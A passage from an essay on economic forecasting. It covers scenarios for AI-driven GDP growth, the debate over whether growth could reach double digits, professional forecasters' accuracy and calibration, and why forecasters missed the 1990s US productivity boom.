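Korinek and colleagues describe modest, substantial and extreme change. The formula has the same form as before, but the share of exposed tasks worth automating becomes the share of occasions on which people actually use AI for those tasks. The average growth rates in the table follow from the paper's GDP index.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
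|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those occasions on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average yearly GDP growth since 2024 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
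| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, close to the exact answer of 0.029. The 0.45 is the 57 percent productivity gain expressed as a logarithm. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, each of the three AI inputs rises by a factor of 2.5 to 3, but together they raise the formula's result by a factor of 20.

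The headline figure of 15 percent is the growth rate in the last twelve months of the extreme scenario, when AI use is spreading fastest. Growth averages about 7 percent over the whole period. The substantial scenario averages 3.4 percent, close to what the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect if AI progress is rapid (3.3 percent a year in 2025–2029 and 3.5 percent in 2045–2049). The gap between the two groups is smaller than the headline numbers suggest, although the surveyed economists were imagining much more powerful AI, with capable robots, than the substantial scenario assumes.

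All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, based on how people use Anthropic's model Claude and on a Census Bureau survey of firms. AI then affected 14 percent of tasks, and people used it about 10 percent of the time when those tasks came up. From these numbers, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.3 percent so far. Reaching 13.4 percent would take a more than thirtyfold increase in three and a half years. According to Anthropic, this would probably require self-improving AI systems and rapid adoption. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

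The model leaves out robots, recessions, financial crises and catastrophes caused by AI. Robots would push growth up and the rest would push it down. The economists expect robots to matter more later, so their estimates stop at 2030.

### Could growth reach double digits?

People inside the AI industry have suggested growth rates that match or exceed the extreme scenario's. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several examples. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could see 30 percent a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the words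 they quote don't specify how long a doubling takes, and an economy growing 15 percent a year also doubles, in five years.

None of the three statements comes with a probability. People at AI companies know more than economists about how good the next models will be, which is a reason to listen to them about capabilities. They have no similar advantage in judging how fast hospitals, builders and government offices will change, and they stand to gain if investors believe them.

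The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" but still think growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely. Their preferred baseline is 4 to 5 percent, about double the usual rate. They suggest starting from the future size of the economy. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year, while one that grows 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. People who consider "twice as rich" a bold forecast might accept "15 percent growth" without noticing how much larger an increase it implies.

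They accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth, because if machines replace workers, adding more machines no longer runs into a shortage of people to operate them. But they list five conditions that all have to hold. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to things that need human workers or scarce materials. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest enough to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks mustn't destroy too much of that output. And AI has to automate research, so that technology advances explosively too.

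The condition about spending draws on what economists call weak links or bottlenecks. Suppose a product takes two steps of one hour each, and a machine takes over one of them completely. Output per worker doubles but can't rise further, however fast the machine becomes, because the other step still takes an hour. That doubling adds about 7 percentage points to yearly growth if it takes ten years, but only 2.3 if it takes thirty. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) applies the same logic to software, which is about 2 percent of the economy, so even free software would add little.

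The history of computing supports this view. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, while US growth has stayed close to 2 percent. But computers always left most of the thinking to people. AI that could do any task would eventually leave no weak link, and Jones thinks growth could then pass 5 percent a year, according to 冷眸's Chinese translation of his essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026). Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their view is compatible with this, and the dispute is mostly about how long the last few weak links will take to remove.

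Writers who expect faster growth had answered much of this before Moll and Imas published. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most unlikely to be decisive, though they thought high confidence was unwarranted. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its GATE simulation model can pass 20 percent once AI does only 30 percent of tasks, though the model's developers warn against relying on the precise numbers. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, by contrast, find that weak links keep output in 2040 only about 4 percent above what it would otherwise be. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the divide to how seriously each camp takes such bottlenecks.

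The extreme Anthropic scenario reaches 15 percent growth without meeting at least two of the five conditions. In it, AI does about half of today's cognitive work and no physical work, and the research channel adds almost nothing (though the fast gains per task may already assume AI that improves itself). So Moll and Imas seem wrong that every condition has to hold, at least for a year or two of double-digit growth. Multiplying five separate probabilities would also understate the chance of such growth, since AI good enough to automate most offices would probably be good at research too.

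Their point about buyers and investment is a stronger objection to the scenario. In the extreme case, more than half of the GDP gain comes from extra capital, and the capital stock rises 56 percent above its normal path within a few years. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because they think investors around the world can finance computing power and build it in a year or two. Workers' total income hardly rises, so owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. The model leaves out any fall in demand that could result.

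In another model, which the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde published in October 2026, automation leads to growth of either 11.7 percent or 2.2 percent a year depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*. How much people save and where they invest matter at least as much as how capable AI becomes. Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that most of their respondents' disagreement about long-run growth came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

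Moll has also bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho pay the philosopher William MacAskill and two others $240,000 if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033, and receive $60,000 from them otherwise. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. The extreme scenario would meet the threshold. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20 percent, so the optimists presumably believe the chance is higher than that and Moll that it is lower. Their estimates could still be close, at 25 and 15 percent for example, but the bet at least implies a range for each side's probability, which most of the debate does not.

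### Scenarios and agreement as evidence

Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them", so it is false to say that Anthropic's economists expect 15 percent growth. They published a conditional forecast, in which growth reaches 15 percent if AI affects half of all tasks, people use it on 60 percent of the occasions, and the other assumptions hold. This is useful because it shows what someone has to believe to expect such growth. To turn the scenarios into an unconditional forecast, readers have to supply their own probabilities. Every 10 percentage points of probability moved from the modest to the extreme scenario raises expected growth in the final year by 1.3 percentage points. Even Moll and Imas, who give a baseline of 4 to 5 percent, write that they are not making an unconditional forecast.

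Agreement among models is also easy to overrate because they can share the same assumptions. Aghion and Bunel's estimate implies a TFP gain of 0.68 points a year, and the substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues implies 0.51. The two teams worked separately, but both used Hulten's theorem and the same ratings of which tasks language models can do. Aghion and Bunel used the ratings for their exposed share, and Korinek and colleagues used them to set the range for 2030. If those ratings are too generous, both estimates are too high, and averaging them won't help.

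The overlap goes well beyond one set of ratings. Jones is an author of the Anthropic scenarios, the weak-links estimate that points the other way, and the earlier theory of automated research. He has been a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026 (the date is from the note to the Chinese translation of his essay). Moll, the scenarios' best-known opponent, commented on a draft of the paper, which takes its treatment of capital from his earlier work. Such overlap is normal in a small field and isn't a sign of bad faith, but ten papers from that field contain much less information than ten independent measurements would.

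In Anthropic's survey of the public, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran the median answers through their model and got results close to the substantial scenario. This match doesn't independently confirm the scenario, because the economists used the same equations and set everything the survey didn't ask about to the scenario's values. The survey does add information about the inputs, on which the public is deeply divided. About 30 percent expect AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expect it to cut the time by at least half.

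## How accurate and well calibrated are macroeconomic forecasters in general?

Professional forecasters typically miss a single year's US growth by 1.5 to 2 percentage points and average growth over five years by a little more than 1 point. Beyond about a year ahead, their forecasts are only slightly more accurate than always predicting the long-run average, and their stated ranges are usually too narrow. Forecasts of AI's effect are too new to have a record, so forecasters' general record is the best available check on whether the ranges in Karger and colleagues' survey are wide enough.

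### How large are the errors?

Forecasters usually measure their errors by the root mean square error, called the typical error here. It is the square root of the average squared miss, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one typical error of the forecast, and 80 percent within 1.28.

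| Forecaster | What they forecast | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Six forecasters pooled by the Federal Reserve | Growth in the current year, forecast in summer | 1.7 |
| | Growth in the next year | 1.8 |
| | Growth in the year after that | 2.2 |
| CBO | Average growth over two years | 1.3 |
| | Average growth over five years | 1.1 |
| Blue Chip (average of about 50 private forecasts) | Average growth over two years | 1.3 |
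| | Average growth over five years | 1.0 |
| White House | Average growth over two years | 1.5 |
| | Average growth over five years | 1.2 |

The first three figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) and cover projections for 2006 to 2025. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) explains that the Fed pools its own policymakers' and staff's errors with those of CBO, the White House, Blue Chip and the SPF. Based on these errors, a forecast of 2 percent growth for next year means roughly a 70 percent chance that growth will be between 0.2 and 3.8 percent. CBO's range for a single year is about as wide. In February 2026, CBO gave a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent.

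Much of the error in these figures comes from a few extraordinary years. In June 2020 the median Fed policymaker projected that GDP would fall 6.5 percent over the year, but it fell only about 1 percent, according to current data. Someone who thinks another pandemic is unlikely could reasonably assume a smaller error in forecasts of next year's growth, but forecasts for ordinary years have also been wrong for reasons nobody identified in advance.

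The other figures come from CBO's 2023 review, which covers five-year forecasts made from 1979 to 2018. CBO's five-year error is 1.2 points on its own longer record, which starts in 1976. Five-year errors are smaller than single-year errors because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. If a forecaster typically missed each year's growth by 2 points, and each miss were independent of the last, the five-year average would typically be off by 2 divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.9 points. The actual error of 1.1 to 1.2 points suggests that forecasters tend to miss in the same direction for several years in a row.

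Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that they are accurate. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), most policymakers put growth in 2026 at between 1.5 and 1.8 percent. The Fed's typical error when forecasting the following year's growth is 1.8 points, so the plausible range of outcomes is about ten times as wide as the range of their forecasts. The close agreement on 2.5 percent among the groups in Karger and colleagues' survey is likewise weak evidence that the forecast is accurate.

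It also makes little difference which established forecaster one follows. Reifschneider and Tulip found only small differences in accuracy among the six sources. CBO compared its errors with those of Blue Chip on 16 combinations of variable and horizon, and each was significantly more accurate on just one. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) similarly found the Bank's forecasts at least as accurate as the average outside forecast. (Averages do tend to beat individuals, which is a separate matter.)

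White House forecasts are a partial exception, because they tend to be too optimistic. Over five years they overestimated growth by 0.5 points a year on average, compared with 0.2 for CBO and 0.1 for Blue Chip. The current administration's economists projected growth of about 4 percent a year from 2025 to 2028. According to the *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* from CRFB, a budget watchdog, actual growth was about 2.5 percent in fiscal 2025 and 2.2 percent in fiscal 2026. CRFB cautions that a miss like this doesn't prove the projection was poor, since later policy changes also affected growth. Still, the pattern across administrations is a reason to discount growth forecasts from anyone who benefits from high numbers, including AI companies.

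### When do experts stop beating a constant?

Breitung and Knüppel (2021), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested how far ahead expert forecasts are more accurate than a constant forecast of the average. They compared the squared errors of forecasts collected by the firm Consensus Economics with the variance of the outcome, which is the mean squared error of that constant forecast. Forecasts of the main macroeconomic variables were barely informative beyond two to four quarters ahead.

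Official GDP data allow a rough version of the same test for the United States. From 2006 to 2025, growth over the four quarters of each year typically differed from its average by about 1.7 percentage points. The Fed's pooled forecasters had a typical error of 1.8 points for the following year and 2.2 for the year after, so they did no better than a constant forecast of that average. The comparison favors the constant forecast, because nobody knew in 2006 what the average would be.

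A fairer rival uses only past data. Suppose that at the start of each year someone had forecast that growth over the next five years would equal average growth since 1948. On the forecasts made from 1979 to 2018, she would have had a typical error of roughly 1.2 points, compared with 1.1 for CBO and 1.0 for Blue Chip. The experts win, but by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. By the formula for weights in the first section, errors of 1.1 and 1.2 would justify a weight of only a little over one-half on the expert forecast. (The two sets of errors are far from independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

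The small advantage is unsurprising, because most of the year-to-year variation in growth comes from recessions and recoveries. These are hard to predict, so forecasters sensibly stay close to the average. Competent experts can therefore score low on this test, but a low score still means that the 2.5 percent forecast deserves about as much trust as a sensible average of past growth, with a small adjustment for what economists know about population, investment and policy.

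### Recessions, and a long run of disappointment

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counted any year in which a country's real GDP fell as a recession, for a total of 153. By April of the year before, the average private forecast had predicted only five of them. Forecasters usually cut their growth forecasts as a recession year went on, but they missed its depth by a wide margin until the year was almost over. Official forecasts did no better than private ones.

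That score sounds worse than it is. Recessions happened in roughly one country-year in ten, and a point forecast is meant to be the middle of the range of outcomes. A forecaster should therefore predict falling GDP only if she thinks a fall is more likely than not, and almost nobody should think that in April of the year before. Someone who correctly saw the chance of recession rise from 10 to 35 percent would still forecast growth, and would be counted as having missed the recession.

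Forecasters also do poorly when judged on the probabilities they give, which is a fairer test. Each quarter the Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its panel for the probability that GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Rudebusch and Williams (2009), in *Forecasting Recessions*, concluded that the panel had essentially no ability to predict recessions a few quarters ahead. A simple model using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates did better. But that model has since given a false alarm, when the gap turned negative in late 2022 and no recession followed in the next two years.

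Forecasting even the current quarter can be hard. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), the panel gave a 37 percent chance that GDP would fall in that quarter, up from 15.4 percent in the previous survey. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent, according to the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), in a year of large swings in imports and inventories. GDP has fallen in roughly one quarter in eight since the survey began, so someone who always said 12 percent would have scored better on that question, though one miss proves little.

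An, Jalles and Loungani also found that forecasters miss strong booms. For forecasts of AI, this matters more than forecasters' record on recessions, because optimists predict a boom that the average forecast doesn't include.

Errors in estimating trend growth last longer than recessions and distort a ten-year forecast more. Lansing and Pyle (2015) found in *Persistent Overoptimism about Economic Growth* that Fed policymakers had persistently overestimated growth since 2007. Their forecasts for a given year typically started high and then came down as disappointing data arrived. In January 2009, most of them put long-run growth at 2.5 to 2.7 percent a year. By June 2025, the median estimate was 1.8 percent.

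CBO also predicted too much growth. It attributes these errors to slower recoveries from recessions since the early 1990s and to a fall in trend productivity growth, which was 1.4 percent a year from 2006 to 2022 after nearly a decade above 3 percent. In the late 1990s, CBO had predicted too little growth. These errors nearly cancel over the whole record, so CBO's average error is close to zero even though its forecasts were too low for long periods and then too high for long periods.

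Some of the measured error also comes from revisions to the data. When CBO prepared its forecast in January 2009, official figures showed GDP falling at an annual rate of 0.5 percent in the third quarter of 2008. Current figures put the fall at 2.1 percent. In 1999 government statisticians began counting software as investment and changed some price indexes, which raised estimated annual growth for 1992 to 1998 by about 0.4 percentage points. Forecasters could hardly have predicted either revision. Anyone who scores today's AI forecasts in 2030 will face the same problem, and a change in how statisticians count AI services could alter the figures by as much as some forecasters expect AI to.

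### Do forecasters know how uncertain they are?

A forecaster with large errors can still be useful if she states her uncertainty correctly. To check this, an analyst turns each SPF panelist's density forecast into an 80 percent interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Suppose a panelist gives a 10 percent chance to growth between 0 and 1 percent, 30 percent to between 1 and 2, 40 percent to between 2 and 3, and 20 percent to between 3 and 4. Her interval runs from 1 to 3.5 percent, assuming she spreads the probability in the last range evenly. The analyst then counts how often actual growth falls inside the panelists' intervals. If the panelists are calibrated, it should do so 80 percent of the time.

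This test provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Thirty panelists answering for 40 years give 1,200 intervals but only 40 outcomes, because all the panelists forecast the same GDP figure each year. With so few outcomes, luck alone could put the share of a calibrated panel's intervals that contain the actual figure anywhere from about 67 to 93 percent.

In *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty* (2003), Giordani and Söderlind studied individual responses to the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) from 1969 to 2001. They found that forecasters underestimated uncertainty about inflation, with similar results for output growth. Later work showed that whether forecasters underestimate uncertainty depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. The SPF asks about growth in particular calendar years, so the horizon shrinks as the year goes on. A forecast made in February for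 the next year is about a period that ends almost two years later, while one made in November for the current year comes when most of that year has passed.

*Forecast Uncertainty—Ex Ante and Ex Post* (Clements 2014) compared the spread of each panelist's stated probabilities with the size of the errors that followed. The forecasters were overconfident at horizons of a year or more and underconfident at short horizons, where their ranges stayed wide even as data for the year came in. Some of this underconfidence may come from the form of the questions. A panelist who is nearly certain that growth will be 2.5 percent can only put all her probability in the range from 2 to 3. If an analyst spreads that probability evenly over the range, her standard deviation appears to be about 0.3 points, however sure she is.

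Clements also found little link between individual forecasters' certainty and their accuracy, so a narrow range is not a sign that an economist knows more than a colleague who gives a wide one.

Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed analyzed forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1982 to 2022, as reported in Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). According to the New York Fed (2024), the forecasters' stated uncertainty was in line with the size of their errors for horizons up to a year, but too low beyond that. The New York Fed's *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), by Del Negro and his colleagues, found that forecasters could also tell uncertain times from calm ones up to a year ahead, but not further.

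Fed policymakers seem to have the same difficulty. Reifschneider and Tulip report that most policymakers had described the outlook as more uncertain than normal in well over half of the projections published since late 2007. Those years did begin with a financial crisis, but that description tells us little when policymakers use it most of the time.

*Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Campbell and Moore, 2024) reports the largest gap between confidence and accuracy. Forecasters in the survey were on average 53 percent confident in their forecasts but were right 23 percent of the time. The survey's ranges are narrow, so a forecaster who predicts growth between 2 and 3 percent is wrong if it comes in at 3.1. But she knows how narrow the range is when she states her confidence, so if she were well calibrated, she would still be right about as often as she expected. The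 result is good evidence that forecasters put too much probability on the range they think most likely. It is weaker evidence about how often a range three or four points wide would miss the actual outcome.

In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) separated the part of each forecast revision that public data could explain from the part that came from the forecaster's own information or judgement. They attribute the biases to forecasters trusting their own information and judgement too much. This fits the decades of overconfidence among experienced forecasters, since people who overrate what they alone know will state ranges that are too narrow. Reifschneider and Tulip add that psychologists find the same bias in experts of many kinds, and that warning people about it does not eliminate it.

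Readers can correct for overconfidence if they know its size. Suppose a panel's 80 percent intervals contain the actual outcome only 60 percent of the time. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, 60 percent of outcomes fall within 0.84 standard deviations of the centre and 80 percent fall within 1.28, so the true uncertainty is 1.28 / 0.84, or about one and a half times what the panel stated. A stated interval of 1.5 to 3.5 percent should then be widened to roughly 1.0 to 4.0 percent.

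### Growth over several decades

Researchers can't yet check forecasts for 2050 or 2100 against outcomes, so they have compared experts' probabilities with what the history of growth implies. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) used a survey of growth experts and a statistical model of slow swings in past growth. It estimated that world GDP per person will grow by a median of 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, which is much more uncertainty than earlier forecasts had implied.

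A standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points in annual growth makes a large difference over 90 years. At 2.1 percent a year, people in 2100 would be about 6.5 times as rich as in 2010. At 1.0 percent, one standard deviation lower, they would be 2.4 times as rich, and at 3.2 percent, one standard deviation higher, they would be 17 times as rich.

Long averages might seem easier to predict than short ones, since good and bad years cancel out. The usual way to write this is

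variance of average growth over h years ≈ (yearly variance ÷ h) + variance of the trend

If growth varies by 2 points from year to year, that variation contributes a standard deviation of only 0.2 points to average growth over 90 years. Nearly all of the 1.1 points must come from uncertainty about the trend, which doesn't shrink with time. Experts who disagree about growth to 2100 are disagreeing about the trend, which is also what AI would affect.

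*An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) relied on statistics alone, using GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to simulate the next hundred years. Modelling the countries together gave narrower forecast ranges than modelling each one separately, because a country's long-run path depends partly on how it compares with the rest of the world. The ranges for 100 years of growth were still very wide.

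Both studies support a wide range for growth in the late 2040s, even without AI. They are less useful for deciding whether explosive growth is possible. A statistical model projects the kinds of slow change found in its data, and world growth has not reached double digits in any year since 1900. The experts in the 2018 study could have allowed for explosive growth, but they answered before the current generation of AI existed.

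### Is the range in the AI survey too narrow?

In Karger and colleagues' study, the median economist gave an 80 percent interval of 1.0 to 4.0 percent for average growth in 2025–2029. On a bell curve, an 80 percent interval is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so this one implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The table compares it with 80 percent intervals based on past five-year forecast errors, all centered on 2.5 percent.

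| Basis | Standard deviation or typical error | 80 percent interval around 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median economist in the AI survey | 1.2 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| CBO's five-year errors since 1976 | 1.2 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| Blue Chip's five-year errors, 1979–2018 | 1.0 | 1.2 to 3.8 |
| CBO's errors, if the first year is already known | 1.0 | 1.3 to 3.7 |

The economists' interval matches CBO's record almost exactly, but the last row is the fairest comparison because most of 2025 was over when the economists answered. A forecaster who knows the first of five years has to guess only the other four, which cuts the expected error by about a fifth. By this standard, the economists' interval is slightly wider than necessary, and the pooled interval of 0.73 to 4.56 percent is wider still.

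The SPF's overconfidence at long horizons therefore doesn't seem to have carried over to this survey. One possible reason is that respondents saw a chart of past growth while answering, which may have anchored their ranges as well as their best guesses. Since 1976, US growth over five calendar years has fallen outside 1 to 4 percent in only about one window in seven, mostly in the mid-1980s, the late 1990s and the years around the 2008 crisis. Someone who knew only that history, like the climatological forecaster in the first section, would give roughly the same range as the economists.

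The historical error is uncertain because the forecasts from 1979 to 2018 overlap heavily and cover only about nine separate five-year periods. The true typical error could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.0 points. If it is 2.0, an interval of 1.0 to 4.0 would contain the actual outcome only about 55 percent of the time.

The match with history is also less comforting because a range as wide as past errors is wide enough only if AI adds no uncertainty. Past errors do include some breaks, such as the productivity boom of the late 1990s and the slowdown after 2005, but nothing like the rapid scenario. In the last row of the table, the economists' range leaves some room for AI. Variances add, so the extra standard deviation is the square root of 1.2² − 1.0², or about 0.7 percentage points. The economists' own median forecasts for the three scenarios (2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent), weighted by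 their probabilities, have a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points, so their range is consistent with what they believe about AI.

The economists' range is too narrow for someone who believes that powerful AI would have much larger effects. Suppose she accepts their range for an ordinary economy but sees a 10 percent chance that powerful AI would lift average growth in 2025–2029 to around 6 percent. Her 90th percentile would then be about 4.9 percent, compared with the economists' 4.0 percent.

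For 2045–2049, the median economist's interval of 0.4 to 5.0 percent implies a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Combining the ordinary five-year error of 1.2 points with the 1.1 points of trend uncertainty that Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus estimated gives a benchmark of 1.6. This benchmark is crude because the first figure is for total US output and the second is for world output per person over a much longer period. Still, the economists' long-run range, which is slightly wider, also looks wide enough for an economy that changes as it has in the past.

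## Did forecasters see the 1990s productivity boom coming?

Almost no forecasters saw the boom coming. Growth in US labour productivity rose by about one percentage point around 1995 as firms spent heavily on computers and software, but the main forecasters barely raised their long-run forecasts until 2000. They then expected the faster growth to last, but it faded around 2005. The boom is the closest recent precedent for AI because a new technology caused a structural break while several groups of experts were publishing long-run forecasts every year.

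### The forecasts and the outcome

Before the boom, productivity had grown about 1.4 percent a year since 1973, half the rate of the previous quarter-century. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics, remarked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and in 1993 Paul Krugman worried that productivity growth might fall. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, reconstruct what economists believed at each date. In January 1997 CBO projected productivity growth of 1.15 percent a year for the next decade. A month later the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the White House's economists, forecast 1.2 percent.

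SPF forecasters were slightly more optimistic. Their ten-year forecast stayed at 1.5 percent a year from 1992 to 1998, according to Kishor, while actual growth over the following decade was between 2.1 and 2.7 percent a year. Over ten years, a miss of one point a year adds up to about 10 percent of output per hour.

Forecasts for single years were also wrong, always in the same direction. Krane, an economist at the Chicago Fed, collected the GDP forecasts that Fed policymakers, the White House, CBO, Blue Chip and the SPF made early in each year (Krane 2003).

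| Year | Range of the five forecasts | Official estimate the next spring | Official estimate in mid-2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2.0–2.2% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 1997 | 1.9–2.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| 1998 | 2.0–2.4% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 1999 | 1.8–2.8% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 2000 | 2.9–3.6% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 2001 | 2.3–3.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

All five forecasters' predictions were too low in every year from 1996 to 1999, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. Between 1980 and 1995, none of them had missed in the same direction four years in a row.

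Forecasters kept underestimating growth because they treated almost every surprise as temporary. For example, the Blue Chip panel underestimated growth in the first half of 1998 by 1.5 points, then raised its forecast for the second half by only 0.3 points. When forecasting more than a couple of quarters ahead, forecasters stayed close to their estimate of trend GDP growth, which was 2 to 2.5 percent. About 1 percent of that came from a growing workforce and 1 to 1.5 percent from productivity. The productivity figure was outdated, so it pulled down the GDP forecast year after year.

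Schuh (2001) found in *An Evaluation of Recent Macroeconomic Forecast Errors* that essentially all the individual forecasters in the SPF and *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists underestimated GDP growth over 1996–2000, so following a better forecaster wouldn't have helped.

### What the official figures showed at the time

Published data gave forecasters little reason to expect a boom. In February 1997 the BLS reported that productivity had grown only 0.7 percent a year over the previous ten years. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, used old editions of the official data to reconstruct what economists could see each January. The last column below averages the latest three years in each edition.

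| Early in | SPF long-run forecast (mean) | CBO | CEA | Growth over the previous three years, as then published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 1996 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1997 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 1999 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 2000 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 2001 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 2004 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 3.7% |

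The 1995 row helps explain why forecasters were cautious. In January 1995, productivity seemed to have grown by 2.1 percent a year, but by January 1996 statisticians had cut their growth estimate for 1994 from 2.2 to 0.5 percent and their estimate for 1993 from 1.5 to 0.2 percent. Anyone who had announced a boom before those revisions would have looked wrong after them.

The boom began around the end of 1995, but early statistics did not show it in its first year. The BLS first estimated 1996 productivity growth at 0.8 percent, then raised the figure to 1.9 percent a year later and 2.7 percent by 2007. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) reports that, in the first estimates, yearly productivity growth slowed from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent in the third quarter of 1996. Revised data show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent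 over the same period.

The first large revision came from better data on working time. The Hours at Work Survey for 1996 led the BLS to cut its estimate of growth in hours that year by 0.6 percentage points. The BLS also raised its estimate of output growth.

The second came in 1999, when statisticians began to count software as investment. Until then they had subtracted a firm's software purchases, like its electricity bill, when calculating the value it added. Afterwards they counted software spending towards GDP, as they did spending on machines. This raised measured output but not hours, so measured productivity rose. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares three estimates of average productivity growth in 1989–1995: 0.89 percent in the data of September 1996, 1.40 percent in February 2000 and 1.51 percent in June 2026.

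However, the new treatment of software did not create the boom. According to the 2000 *Economic Report of the President*, which Edge and colleagues cite, the new methods added 0.4 percentage points to yearly GDP growth in 1987–1994 but only 0.2 points in 1995–1998, so they made the measured acceleration smaller.

### Did the forecasters fail, or the statistics?

The forecasters have a good defence for the years up to 1997. The SPF's forecast of 1.5 percent was twice the growth rate in the official ten-year record, so the panel already expected faster growth than the record showed. Having the revised data would have helped little, because growth was still weak in 1993, 1994 and 1995, at 0.5, 1.3 and 0.6 percent. When Edge and colleagues applied a simple rule for updating an estimate of trend growth to the revised data, it gave 1.7 percent in 1995 and still only 1.8 percent in 1999.

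Part of the forecast error also comes from a change in how statisticians measured productivity. The 1996 forecasts used the measure of the time, while the later figures of 2.1 to 2.7 percent include software. In late 1999, SPF panelists said on average that the new methods had changed their forecasts of long-run growth by about 0.2 percentage points. That change could account for more than a quarter of the jump in the SPF's productivity forecast between 1999 and 2000.

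The defence is weaker for 1998 and 1999. By January 1999 the published data showed productivity growth averaging 2.0 percent over three years, yet the CEA still forecast 1.3 percent. The GDP forecasts are harder still to excuse, because the errors in Krane's comparison are large even against the estimates published the following spring. Forecasters could see each time that the economy had beaten their forecast. They could also see that unemployment and inflation were both low, which suggested the economy could grow faster than they had assumed.

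The productivity data gave them a reason to discount all this. If GDP grew about 3 percent in 1996 and productivity only 0.8 percent, most of the growth must have come from extra hours. Such growth stops when employers run out of people to hire. The faulty statistics made a lasting change look temporary.

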